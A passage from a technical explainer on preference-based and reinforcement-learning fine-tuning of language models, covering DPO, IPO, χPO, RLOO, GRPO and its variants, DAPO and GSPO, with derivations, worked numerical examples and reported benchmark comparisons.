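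The best evidence for keeping a penalty comes from asynchronous training, in which the model learns from responses that older versions of it generated. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way on a number puzzle, with $\beta = 0.005$ and three levels of delay. Some runs without a penalty became unstable, while both $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss kept training steady, even though neither gives an unbiased gradient on such old data. A program checked the answers, so the benefit did not come from correcting for a flawed reward. A limit on the distance from the rollout policy might provide the same stability without tying the model to its starting point.

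## Replacing the reinforcement-learning loop with a preference loss

DPO (direct preference optimisation, 2023) trains a language model on pairs of responses that people have ranked. It needs no reward model or value network, and the model generates no text during training. Shen and colleagues place DPO outside the policy-gradient family because it replaces expected reward with a different objective. DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) share an optimum under certain conditions, but real preference data often don't meet those conditions.

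### From reward to preference loss

Each item in a preference dataset has a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. RLHF usually fits its reward model to such pairs with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers one response to the other as

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

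Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

The policy that maximises this reward minus the KL penalty is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}/Z$, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve that formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The intractable $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, which both responses in a pair share, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels in the difference between their rewards. DPO then puts the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown $\pi^*$. Let $u(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the log-ratio of a response. The negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability is the DPO loss:

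$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \beta\, [\, u(y_w) - u(y_l) \,] \big)$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −48. After some training, the model gives them −49 and −50. The log-ratios are +1 and −2, so the gap is 3 and the margin inside $\sigma$ is 0.3. The model therefore implies a 57% chance of the person's actual choice, and the loss is 0.55. At the start of training both log-ratios were zero, so the implied chance was 50% and the loss was 0.69.

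The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, both with weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. The weight is 0.043 in the example and would be 0.005 at a margin of 3, so pairs the model already separates clearly have little influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

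*SP^2DPO* (2026) explains that $\beta$ scales the margin and so controls how far the policy moves to satisfy a preference. The gap between the log-ratios must reach 22 at $\beta = 0.1$ to imply a 90% chance of the observed choice, but only 4.4 at $\beta = 0.5$.

### When DPO and RLHF agree

Rafailov and colleagues prove that the change of variables loses no generality. Any reward function equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term affects neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. Minimising the DPO loss over all policies is thus equivalent to fitting the best reward function and then solving the KL-penalised problem exactly.

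Minimising the preference loss finds the optimal policy for people's true reward only if their preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the data cover the possible responses, and the network can represent that policy. The Bradley-Terry model fails, for example, if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no three scores can produce that cycle.

If the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences badly, that is no reason to prefer RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward model over DPO. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two methods have the same optimum as long as a best-fitting reward exists, so both optimise the same badly fitting reward. When preferences are unanimous, no best-fitting reward exists and the result does not apply.

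### Unanimous preferences and IPO

If everyone prefers one of two responses, the Bradley-Terry model fits better the larger the reward gap, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. An infinite gap overwhelms any KL penalty. Suppose the two responses have equal probability under the reference model, and $\beta = 10$, a very strong penalty. If 80% of people prefer the first response, the optimal policy gives it a probability of 53%. If 99% prefer it, the probability is 61%. If everyone prefers it, the probability is 100%, as it would be at any other $\beta$.

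Real datasets often have one label per pair, which makes every preference look unanimous. Even with three labels, a response that 80% of people prefer wins all three about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this affects RLHF less in practice because its reward model underfits the data and never reaches extreme rewards. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model, though stopping training early can replace some of it.

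Their remedy, IPO (identity preference optimisation), replaces the unbounded reward with the probability that a response beats another one drawn from the data, which cannot exceed 1. The loss for one pair becomes

$$\left( u(y_w) - u(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta} \right)^2$$

In the worked example, the gap is 3 and the target is 5, so the IPO loss is $(3 - 5)^2 = 4$. Unlike DPO's loss, it rises again if the gap exceeds the target. If two responses start out equally likely and the preference is unanimous, the preferred response ends up with a probability of 51% at $\beta = 10$, 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 99% at $\beta = 0.1$ under IPO.

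Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference on problems with three actions. When the data ranked all three, DPO converged to always choosing the top-ranked action at every $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when $\beta$ was large. They did not train a language model, so these tests support the mathematics but give little evidence of how much the problem matters at scale.

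*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO sets the same target gap for every pair, so the loss pushes near-ties too far apart and limits the gap for clear wins. Several labels per pair would reduce the problem, because the split between them indicates how strong the preference is, which a single label cannot do. If 80% of the labels on a pair favoured the first response, the best gap at $\beta = 0.1$ would be 3 instead of 5.

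The IPO target is also relative to the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a model can reach zero IPO loss and still give the rejected response the higher probability. At $\beta = 0.1$, reaching the target multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of the preferred response by about 148. If the rejected response was 1,000 times more likely under the reference model, it would still be about seven times more likely after training.

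### What the pairs leave undetermined

The DPO and IPO losses depend only on the gap between two log-ratios. The loss in the worked example would be the same if the preferred response had fallen from −50 to −52 and the rejected one from −48 to −53. Both would then have lost probability to responses outside the pair. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the general point that these losses control the ratio between two responses, which does not keep the policy as a whole close to the reference model.

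*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an extreme case with three responses. The preference data rank the first above the second, and the reference model never produces the third. A policy that assigns them probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss, although it nearly always gives a response that nobody has judged. RLHF rules this policy out because its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite.

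IPO's loss also fails to constrain the probability of responses missing from the data. Suppose the reference model gives three responses equal probability, the data compare only the first two, and the first is always preferred. At $\beta = 1$, probabilities of 62%, 38% and 0% minimise the loss, and so do 0.6%, 0.4% and 99%. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that IPO's divergence from the reference model can be unbounded when the data leave responses out.

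These policies are worst cases that the loss permits. Training starts at the reference model and takes small steps, so it may never reach them. But RLHF guards against them more directly, by sampling from the current policy and applying the KL penalty to those samples.

### A stronger penalty for unfamiliar responses

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that even a perfectly enforced KL penalty is too weak when the data cover only some responses. Their example has four responses. For a dataset of ten pairs, the reference model gives the "safe" response a probability of 50%, a poor one 40% and two rare ones 5% each. The safe response has a reward of 0.5 and the poor one 0. One rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner does not know which.

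There is about a 12% chance that neither rare response appears in the ten pairs. The data then cannot distinguish them, and the learner may pick the wrong one. If it does, and $\beta = 0.1$, the policies are as follows:

| Response | True reward | Reference | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| Rare, good | 1 | 5% | under 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Rare, bad | 0 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
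| Poor | 0 | 40% | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| Average true reward | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

In an example analysed by Huang and colleagues, DPO lowers the probability of both responses in the data, including the preferred one, and moves almost all the probability to a response outside the data. Other researchers had seen both probabilities fall when training real language models. Huang and colleagues attribute the fall in this example to generalisation, because a restricted set of possible policies forces the learner to extrapolate to unseen responses.

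χPO, their alternative, adds a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the average probability ratio between the policy and the reference model. KL grows only with the average logarithm of that ratio. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL optimum can multiply a response's probability by up to about 22,000, while χPO's optimum can multiply it by roughly 11. In the code, the change replaces $\log z$ in DPO's loss with $z + \log z$, where $z$ is the ratio of policy to reference probability, and clips the resulting margin.

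Using the same $\beta$ for both methods favours χPO because its penalty is stronger. At $\beta = 0.5$, DPO would score about 0.34 in this example, not far behind χPO. Huang and colleagues show that the difference becomes large as the dataset grows and the rare responses become rarer. Under these conditions, DPO's error shrinks exponentially more slowly than χPO's, even with the best $\beta$ for each method.

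They also prove a guarantee for χPO. Let $C$ be the average ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the responses of a comparison policy $\pi$. In the example, $C$ is 2 for a policy that always gives the safe response and 20 for one that always gives a particular rare response. With a suitable $\beta$ and $n$ preference pairs, χPO's expected reward falls short of the comparison policy's by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$. The learned policy is therefore competitive with any policy that the data cover well. DPO's error instead depends on the worst-covered policy that the network could represent, even if the comparison policy is well covered.

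The theorem assumes the network can represent the optimum under the mixed penalty. The best $\beta$ depends on quantities unknown in advance, and the bound contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. For $R = 5$ that factor is about 22,000, so, like TRPO's bound, it shows how the error behaves without giving a useful figure for a real training run. Huang and colleagues attribute the exponential factor to the Bradley-Terry model itself.

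### Single labels and no reference model

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, 2024) trains on unpaired responses, each labelled good or bad. It compares a response's log-ratio with an estimate of the policy's current KL divergence from the reference model. The loss falls as the log-ratio rises above that estimate for good responses and drops below it for bad ones, with diminishing returns in both directions. A company can therefore train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, who seldom see two answers to the same question.

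SimPO (simple preference optimisation, 2024) keeps the preference pairs but drops the reference model. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token and trains the model to score the preferred response above the rejected one by a fixed margin. Averaging removes the advantage that short responses have when log-probabilities are summed. Because the score is the model's own likelihood per token, a low loss on a pair means that the model ranks the two responses correctly, which DPO and IPO do not ensure. SimPO has no term for the distance from the starting model, so only the learning rate and the length of training limit how far the model moves from it.

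### DPO against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues first compared DPO with PPO on writing positive film reviews, using a classifier as the true reward. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL. It also beat a version of PPO that received the true reward. Since the two methods have the same optimum, this suggests that PPO was optimising the objective poorly.

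"Direct Preference Optimization" also tests the method on a 6-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. There was no working PPO model for dialogue, so the paper compares DPO with picking the best of 128 responses.

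In 2024, better-tuned versions of PPO overtook DPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* reports that PPO beat DPO on every task, from dialogue to competitive programming, once it had large batches, normalised advantages and a slowly updated reference model. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied the data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts separately, and found that the choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. PPO led DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains, while better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes one way to improve preference data, by removing pairs in which a reward model scores the rejected response at least as high as the preferred one.

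Part of PPO's lead over DPO may come from fresh samples, since PPO learns from the current policy's responses and ordinary DPO learns from a fixed dataset. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin et al., 2025) tested this idea by regenerating DPO's pairs during training, either continuously or at intervals. On mathematics and instruction following, both versions performed about as well as GRPO, and all three clearly beat DPO on fixed data. Regenerating the pairs brings back much of the computation that DPO avoids, though less of it when done only at intervals.

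DPO's practical advantage is that it replaces the reinforcement-learning loop with training on a fixed dataset, which resembles ordinary supervised learning. Before training starts, engineers can inspect all the data and compute the reference model's log-probabilities once. Rafailov and colleagues hardly tuned $\beta$ for their summarisation results.

Meta used DPO for Llama 3 (2024), whose largest model has 405 billion parameters, and reported that DPO needed less computation than PPO and produced models that followed instructions better. Meta also added a term to the loss that trains directly on the preferred responses, to stop their probability from falling. Huang and colleagues prove that adding such a term does not in general give a guarantee like χPO's. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 (2025) with DPO between supervised training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

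## Replacing the value network with a group average

RLOO and GRPO keep the reinforcement-learning loop but drop one of its most resource-intensive parts, the value network (or critic) that PPO uses to estimate advantages. They instead estimate advantages by comparing the rewards of several responses to the same prompt.

### What the value network contributes

PPO usually computes advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated robots. It starts from the one-step error of the value network, $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, and adds the later errors with shrinking weights:

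$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Suppose a model solves a problem in three steps and earns a reward of 1 at the end. The value network puts the chance of success at 25% before the first step, 25% after it and 60% after the second. Without discounting, the three errors are 0, 0.35 and 0.40, and the advantages depend on $\lambda$:

| Step | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
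|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Second | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With $\lambda = 0$, each step gets credit for the change in predicted success, so the first step gets none. With $\lambda = 1$, the value network is only a baseline, which avoids bias but gives the first step credit for whatever happened later. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the worse problem, because more samples reduce noise but not bias.

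The robots' value networks had a little over 10,000 parameters. For a language model, the value network is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that training and maintaining it takes substantial resources. Its task is also harder, because it must predict from a half-finished solution whether the answer will be right, with only one reward per response to learn from. The VinePPO paper (2024), which replaces the network with extra sampling, tested such networks on reasoning tasks and found that they ranked alternative next steps hardly better than chance.

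Long responses make the choice of $\lambda$ more important. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight on the final reward shrinks by 5% for each token further from the end, falling to 0.6% at 100 tokens and about $5 \times 10^{-23}$ at 1,000. The training signal for the early tokens of a long response therefore comes almost entirely from the value network's predictions. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 gives the final reward full weight at every token, but the value network then serves only as a baseline, and a baseline that needs less compute may be enough.

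### RLOO and the return to REINFORCE

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argued that PPO solves problems that language models barely have. A pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its gradients should be less noisy than those of a randomly initialised robot policy, and it is not worth accepting bias to reduce noise. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward rose steadily with $\lambda$. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm.

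They also treated the whole response as one action, since only a finished response receives a score from the reward model. REINFORCE then needs only a baseline for each prompt. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which Wouter Kool and colleagues proposed in 2019, generates $G$ responses and uses the average reward of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

The policy gradient stays unbiased because the model generates the other responses independently, so the baseline does not depend on response $i$.

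Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on summarising Reddit posts and on dialogue, with GPT-4 judging each response against one from the dataset or from the model before reinforcement learning. The figures are win rates in per cent:

| Method | Baseline | Summaries | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses | Other responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE | Running average of rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
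| Token-level policy gradient, $\lambda = 1$ | Value network | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Value network | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | None | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

A running average of past rewards did at least as well as a trained value network, which is good evidence that the network added little on these tasks. The large gap between RLOO and PPO on the Llama model is weaker evidence. PPO's responses there averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, so the PPO run may have gone wrong. RLOO also had four responses per prompt to learn from. The context length was 512 tokens, so it is unclear whether the same holds for reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens.

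### GRPO on a group of eight

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which subtracts the average reward of the group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Every token of response $y_i$ receives the same advantage. Apart from a KL penalty, the objective uses PPO's clipped term for each token:

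$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\big( \rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i \big)$$

GRPO averages these terms over the $|y_i|$ tokens of each response and then over the group:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{1}{|y_i|} \big( \ell_{i,1} + \ell_{i,2} + \dots + \ell_{i,|y_i|} \big)$$

If two of eight answers to a maths question are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$.

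| Advantage | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | +0.857 | −0.286 |
| Reward minus group mean | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Including the answer's own reward in the group mean only rescales the advantage, although it seems to break the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that subtracting the group mean gives the RLOO advantage multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, which is 7/8 here. A slightly higher learning rate compensates for this factor.

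If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the eight responses. This happens with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$, where $p$ is the chance that a single answer is correct. The probability is under 1% at $p = 0.5$ but 66% at $p = 0.05$. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would produce no update. With groups of 64, the figure would still be 17%, partly because the model got 11% of the problems right every time or wrong every time. DAPO discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples new ones.

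### Dividing by response length

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first model in its DeepSeek-R1 paper (2025), by applying GRPO to a base model without supervised fine-tuning. The model's responses grew steadily longer during training, which many researchers took as a sign that it was developing reasoning skills. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the factor $1/|y_i|$ may explain part of the growth.

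In the group of eight, each token in a 500-token correct answer has a weight of $1.73/500 = 0.0035$, and each token in a 2,000-token correct answer has a quarter of that. Among correct answers, the update therefore favours short ones. Wrong answers have negative weights, about −0.0012 per token at 500 tokens and −0.0003 at 2,000, so the update pushes each token down less in a long wrong answer than in a short one.

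The policy gradient does not contain the factor $1/|y_i|$. Dividing every response's term by the same constant would be harmless, but the length depends on what the model generates. With fresh samples and the mean and standard deviation held fixed, the update follows the gradient of the average of $A_i/|y_i|$. The policy can increase that average by making its wrong answers longer, without solving any more problems.

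Liu and colleagues propose a correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which removes the division by response length and by the standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition maths questions with each method. Under both, responses grew longer as reward rose, but after reward levelled off, only GRPO's kept getting longer. On five test sets, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's. Accuracy was about the same, so the main benefit was that the model wasted fewer tokens.

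The experiment changed both divisors at once, which also changed the size of the updates, so it does not isolate the effect of length. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that not dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages nearly three times smaller in a group of eight with one success, while not dividing by the length can make the loss thousands of times larger. Optimisers such as Adam largely cancel a constant change of scale, but a simpler optimiser would need a new learning rate.

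Length bias also occurs in PPO, which uses a value network. Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source PPO programs they checked, some of which predate GRPO. Lambert's *Language model reinforcement learning at a glance* also writes PPO's loss with a division by length. Some findings made with GRPO still hold when the bias is removed. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct answers with training on only wrong ones, and found the same trends when it repeated the comparison with the unbiased variant.

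### Dividing by the standard deviation

For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick show that a question's GRPO update, before any clipping and ignoring length, equals

$$\sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probability for correct and wrong answers, and $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation. Without the division, the factor would be $\sigma^2$. A group with one success in eight has $\sigma = 0.33$, and an evenly split group has $\sigma = 0.5$. The lopsided group therefore counts 66% as much as the even one under GRPO but only 44% as much under Dr. GRPO.

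Dividing by $\sigma$ thus shifts weight towards questions that the model nearly always or hardly ever solves. The groups of responses to these questions also give the least reliable updates. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that when only one response in a group is correct, all the positive reinforcement comes from that response, so the update also reinforces its accidental features.

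### What GRPO maximises

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives an exact description of the reweighting when groups are very large and the responses come from the current policy. The derivation is for a version of GRPO without clipping, a KL penalty or division by length.

Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. The expected reward is $p$, so the ordinary policy gradient is $\nabla p$, and subtracting a baseline does not change it. In a very large group, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The average GRPO update for the question is then

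$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big( 2 \arcsin \sqrt{p} \big)$$

because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. GRPO therefore maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over questions, whereas REINFORCE and Dr. GRPO maximise the average of $p$. Bay and Yearick credit the result to work by Christos Thrampoulidis and colleagues.

Raising $p$ from 0.05 to 0.10 adds 0.19 to the arcsine objective, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.55 adds only 0.10. The arcsine objective and average accuracy can therefore rank policies differently. Suppose an update raises $p$ from 0.05 to 0.10 on one question and lowers it from 0.55 to 0.48 on another. Average accuracy falls from 30% to 29%, but the arcsine objective rises.

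The extra weight on hard questions is much smaller with the small groups used in practice. Davis and Recht prove that for any group size, the average update is still the gradient of some function of $p$. For groups of eight, their formula gives a weight on $\nabla p$ of 1.86 at $p = 0.5$ and 2.47 at $p = 0.05$, a ratio of 1.3, compared with 2.3 in the large-group limit. Many groups on hard questions contain no correct answer and contribute nothing to the update, which cancels much of the extra weight.

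Bay and Yearick also ran a simulation with 6,000 artificial questions and groups of eight. After 150 steps, the success rate on the hardest quarter of the questions was 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. Each question had its own parameter, so progress on one could never harm another. In a language model, all questions share the same weights, and the choice of objective matters mainly when questions compete.

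GRPO's division by the standard deviation defines a legitimate objective, the arcsine objective, which has the same optimum as average accuracy if the model can learn to answer every question correctly. GRPO is still a heuristic, partly because nobody has derived the arcsine from a goal that developers have. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any such transformation to plain accuracy. The derivation also gives only the direction of an update, with no bound on how far the policy can safely move, and it does not cover the division by length in the published method.

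### REINFORCE++

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) still normalises advantages, but computes the standard deviation over the whole batch, often 1,024 responses or more. One response hardly affects the standard deviation of such a large batch, so dividing by it has nearly the same effect as changing the learning rate and doesn't give some questions more weight than others.

The basic version needs only one response per prompt and subtracts the batch average, which doesn't account for how hard each prompt is. If the batch average is 0.5, a correct answer to a question that the model solves 95% of the time is still strongly reinforced. This adds noise to the gradient but doesn't bias it. A second version, for reasoning and tool use, subtracts the group mean and then divides by the batch's standard deviation. Both versions remove GRPO's difficulty bias, but as the paper writes them,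 they still divide by response length and so keep its length bias.

In GRPO, no advantage in a group of $G$ responses can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is about 2.65 for eight responses. Advantages therefore can't explode when the rewards in a group are nearly equal, as Hu and colleagues warn they do. The real danger is that GRPO enlarges trivial differences between scores from a reward model. If seven responses score 0.500 and one scores 0.501, the last gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a lone correct answer among seven wrong ones.

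With one response per prompt, REINFORCE++ matched GRPO on a chat benchmark, scoring 46.7 against 46.8. On maths problems with a Python tool, the version that samples a group of responses per prompt averaged 24.1%, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. When trained on only 30 competition problems, GRPO reached 95% on those and 0% on the next year's competition, while REINFORCE++ reached 71% and 2.5%. The REINFORCE++ paper calls GRPO's result catastrophic overfitting, but the gap between the two methods on the later competition is less than one of its 30 questions.

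An outside comparison found no advantage for REINFORCE++. *GPG* (Mao, Dong and Dou, 2025) used both methods to train three models in tool use, then averaged each model's scores over ten maths and question-answering benchmarks. The averages were 50.4, 56.5 and 51.1 with GRPO, and 49.7, 54.9 and 51.1 with REINFORCE++.

### The case for keeping a value network

A group average gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a model reasons correctly for 3,000 tokens and then makes an arithmetic slip, GRPO lowers the probability of every token in the response. With an accurate value network, most of the penalty would fall on the slip. Group averaging also requires several attempts from the same starting point, which is easy for a maths question but slow or impossible for an agent that changes a live database.

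VAPO (2025), from ByteDance, showed that a value network can work on long reasoning if its training is fixed. VAPO first trains the network on responses from the unchanged starting model, so that its early predictions are not arbitrary. It then trains the network towards the actual final rewards ($\lambda = 1$), while the policy's $\lambda$ rises with response length, to about 0.996 at 5,000 tokens. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 60% with VAPO, 50% with DAPO, 47% with DeepSeek's GRPO recipe and 5% with ordinary PPO. Without the initial training of the value network, the VAPO score fell to 11%.

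These results suggest that PPO's failures on long answers came largely from badly trained value networks. The value network may not account for all of VAPO's lead over GRPO, however, because VAPO also changed the clipping range, averaged the loss over tokens and trained the model to imitate correct answers directly.

Extra sampling can provide finer-grained credit assignment without a value network. VinePPO restarts generation from intermediate points in a response and averages the rewards of the continuations, much like TRPO's vine scheme. This suits language models well because they can resume from any partial text. Mao and colleagues branch at tool calls and give each token the average advantage of all the trajectories that share the text before it. This beat GRPO by 1.8 to 4.2 points on their ten benchmarks, and they argue that scoring only whole trajectories is too coarse for tasks with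 many tool calls.

Interest in value networks continued in 2026. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) cites several projects on training them for language models, including EVPO, which adapts how much the training relies on the value network, and JustRL-II, which uses one to train small models on reasoning of up to 128,000 tokens. GRPO would spread a single reward evenly over a response of that length.

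## Probability ratios over long responses

The exact weight for a whole response is unusable because it is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens. A ratio of 1.01 on each of 1,000 tokens gives a weight of about 21,000. Random variation in the ratios also compounds with length. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, a one-standard-deviation change multiplies or divides the weight of a 1,000-token response by about 5, and that of a 10,000-token response by about 150.

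GRPO avoids the product by weighting each token with its own ratio. Four methods from 2025 (DAPO, GSPO, CISPO and SAPO) change that weight while keeping GRPO's group advantages. All of them produce updates of the form

$$\sum_i c_i \sum_t w_{i,t}\, A_i\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t})$$

where $w_{i,t}$ is the weight on token $t$ of response $i$ and $c_i$ sets how the program averages over tokens. In GRPO, $w_{i,t}$ is the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$, or zero when clipping applies, and $c_i$ is $1/(G|y_i|)$.

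### What a single token's ratio leaves out

Suppose the first 499 tokens of a response have together become twice as likely under the new policy. The new policy would then reach this context twice as often, so token 500 should count double. GRPO ignores this factor. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) works out when the omission is harmless. Writing each ratio as $1+\delta_t$ gives

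$$\prod_t (1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t$$

if the products of two or more $\delta$s are negligible. The token-level objective contains the same sum, so it is a first-order approximation to the objective for whole responses. With $\delta = 0.0001$ on 1,000 tokens, the exact product is 1.105 and the approximation is 1.1. With $\delta = 0.01$, the product is 21,000 and the approximation is 11. The approximation therefore depends on the total change over a response, and a shift per token that is safe for short answers may not be safe for long ones.

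This is the surrogate objective's usual weakness, because it takes its states from the old policy. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the gradient of a surrogate for whole responses has the same form as the gradient of the classical surrogate. This makes possible the explicit divergence limits described in the next section.

### DAPO: more room for unlikely tokens

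*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua, started from a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-32B that scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's recipe. The policy's entropy fell quickly, and its responses to some prompts became nearly identical.

DAPO attributes the fall in entropy to the upper clipping limit. At the usual limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient vanishes, while a token at 0.9 is effectively unlimited because its limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum probability of 1. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 but keeps the lower one at 0.8, since reducing it would let the update push unlikely tokens towards zero. Entropy stayed higher after the change, although the token at 0.01 can still rise only to 0.0128.

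To counter GRPO's length bias, DAPO divides every token's term by the total number of tokens in the group. With one response of 500 tokens and one of 2,000, the factor is 1/2,500 for every token, whereas GRPO would use 1/1,000 in the short response and 1/4,000 in the long one. DAPO also discards groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect.

The paper adds its changes one at a time:

| Recipe | AIME 2024 (%) |
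|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + higher upper clip | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for excessive length | 41 |
| + token-level averaging | 42 |
| + discard uninformative groups | 50 |

DAPO supports its changes with these experiments and does not prove a theorem. Raising the upper clipping limit added two points, less than the value of one question in the 30-question competition, and the gain from each change may depend on the order in which the changes were added. The largest gain came from choosing which groups to train on, which does not involve probability ratios.

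### GSPO: one ratio for the whole response

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a worse failure, in which large models trained with GRPO on long responses sometimes collapsed, and returning to an earlier checkpoint with new settings did not restore training. The problem was acute in mixture-of-experts models, where a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks called experts. In the 48-layer Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 10% of the experts activated for the same response were different after a single update, so token ratios changed sharply.

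The Alibaba team calls GRPO's objective "ill-posed". Importance weights correct a distribution by averaging over many samples, they argue, but GRPO has only one sampled token from each context, so the ratio merely adds noise. Since the reward belongs to the whole response, the ratio should too:

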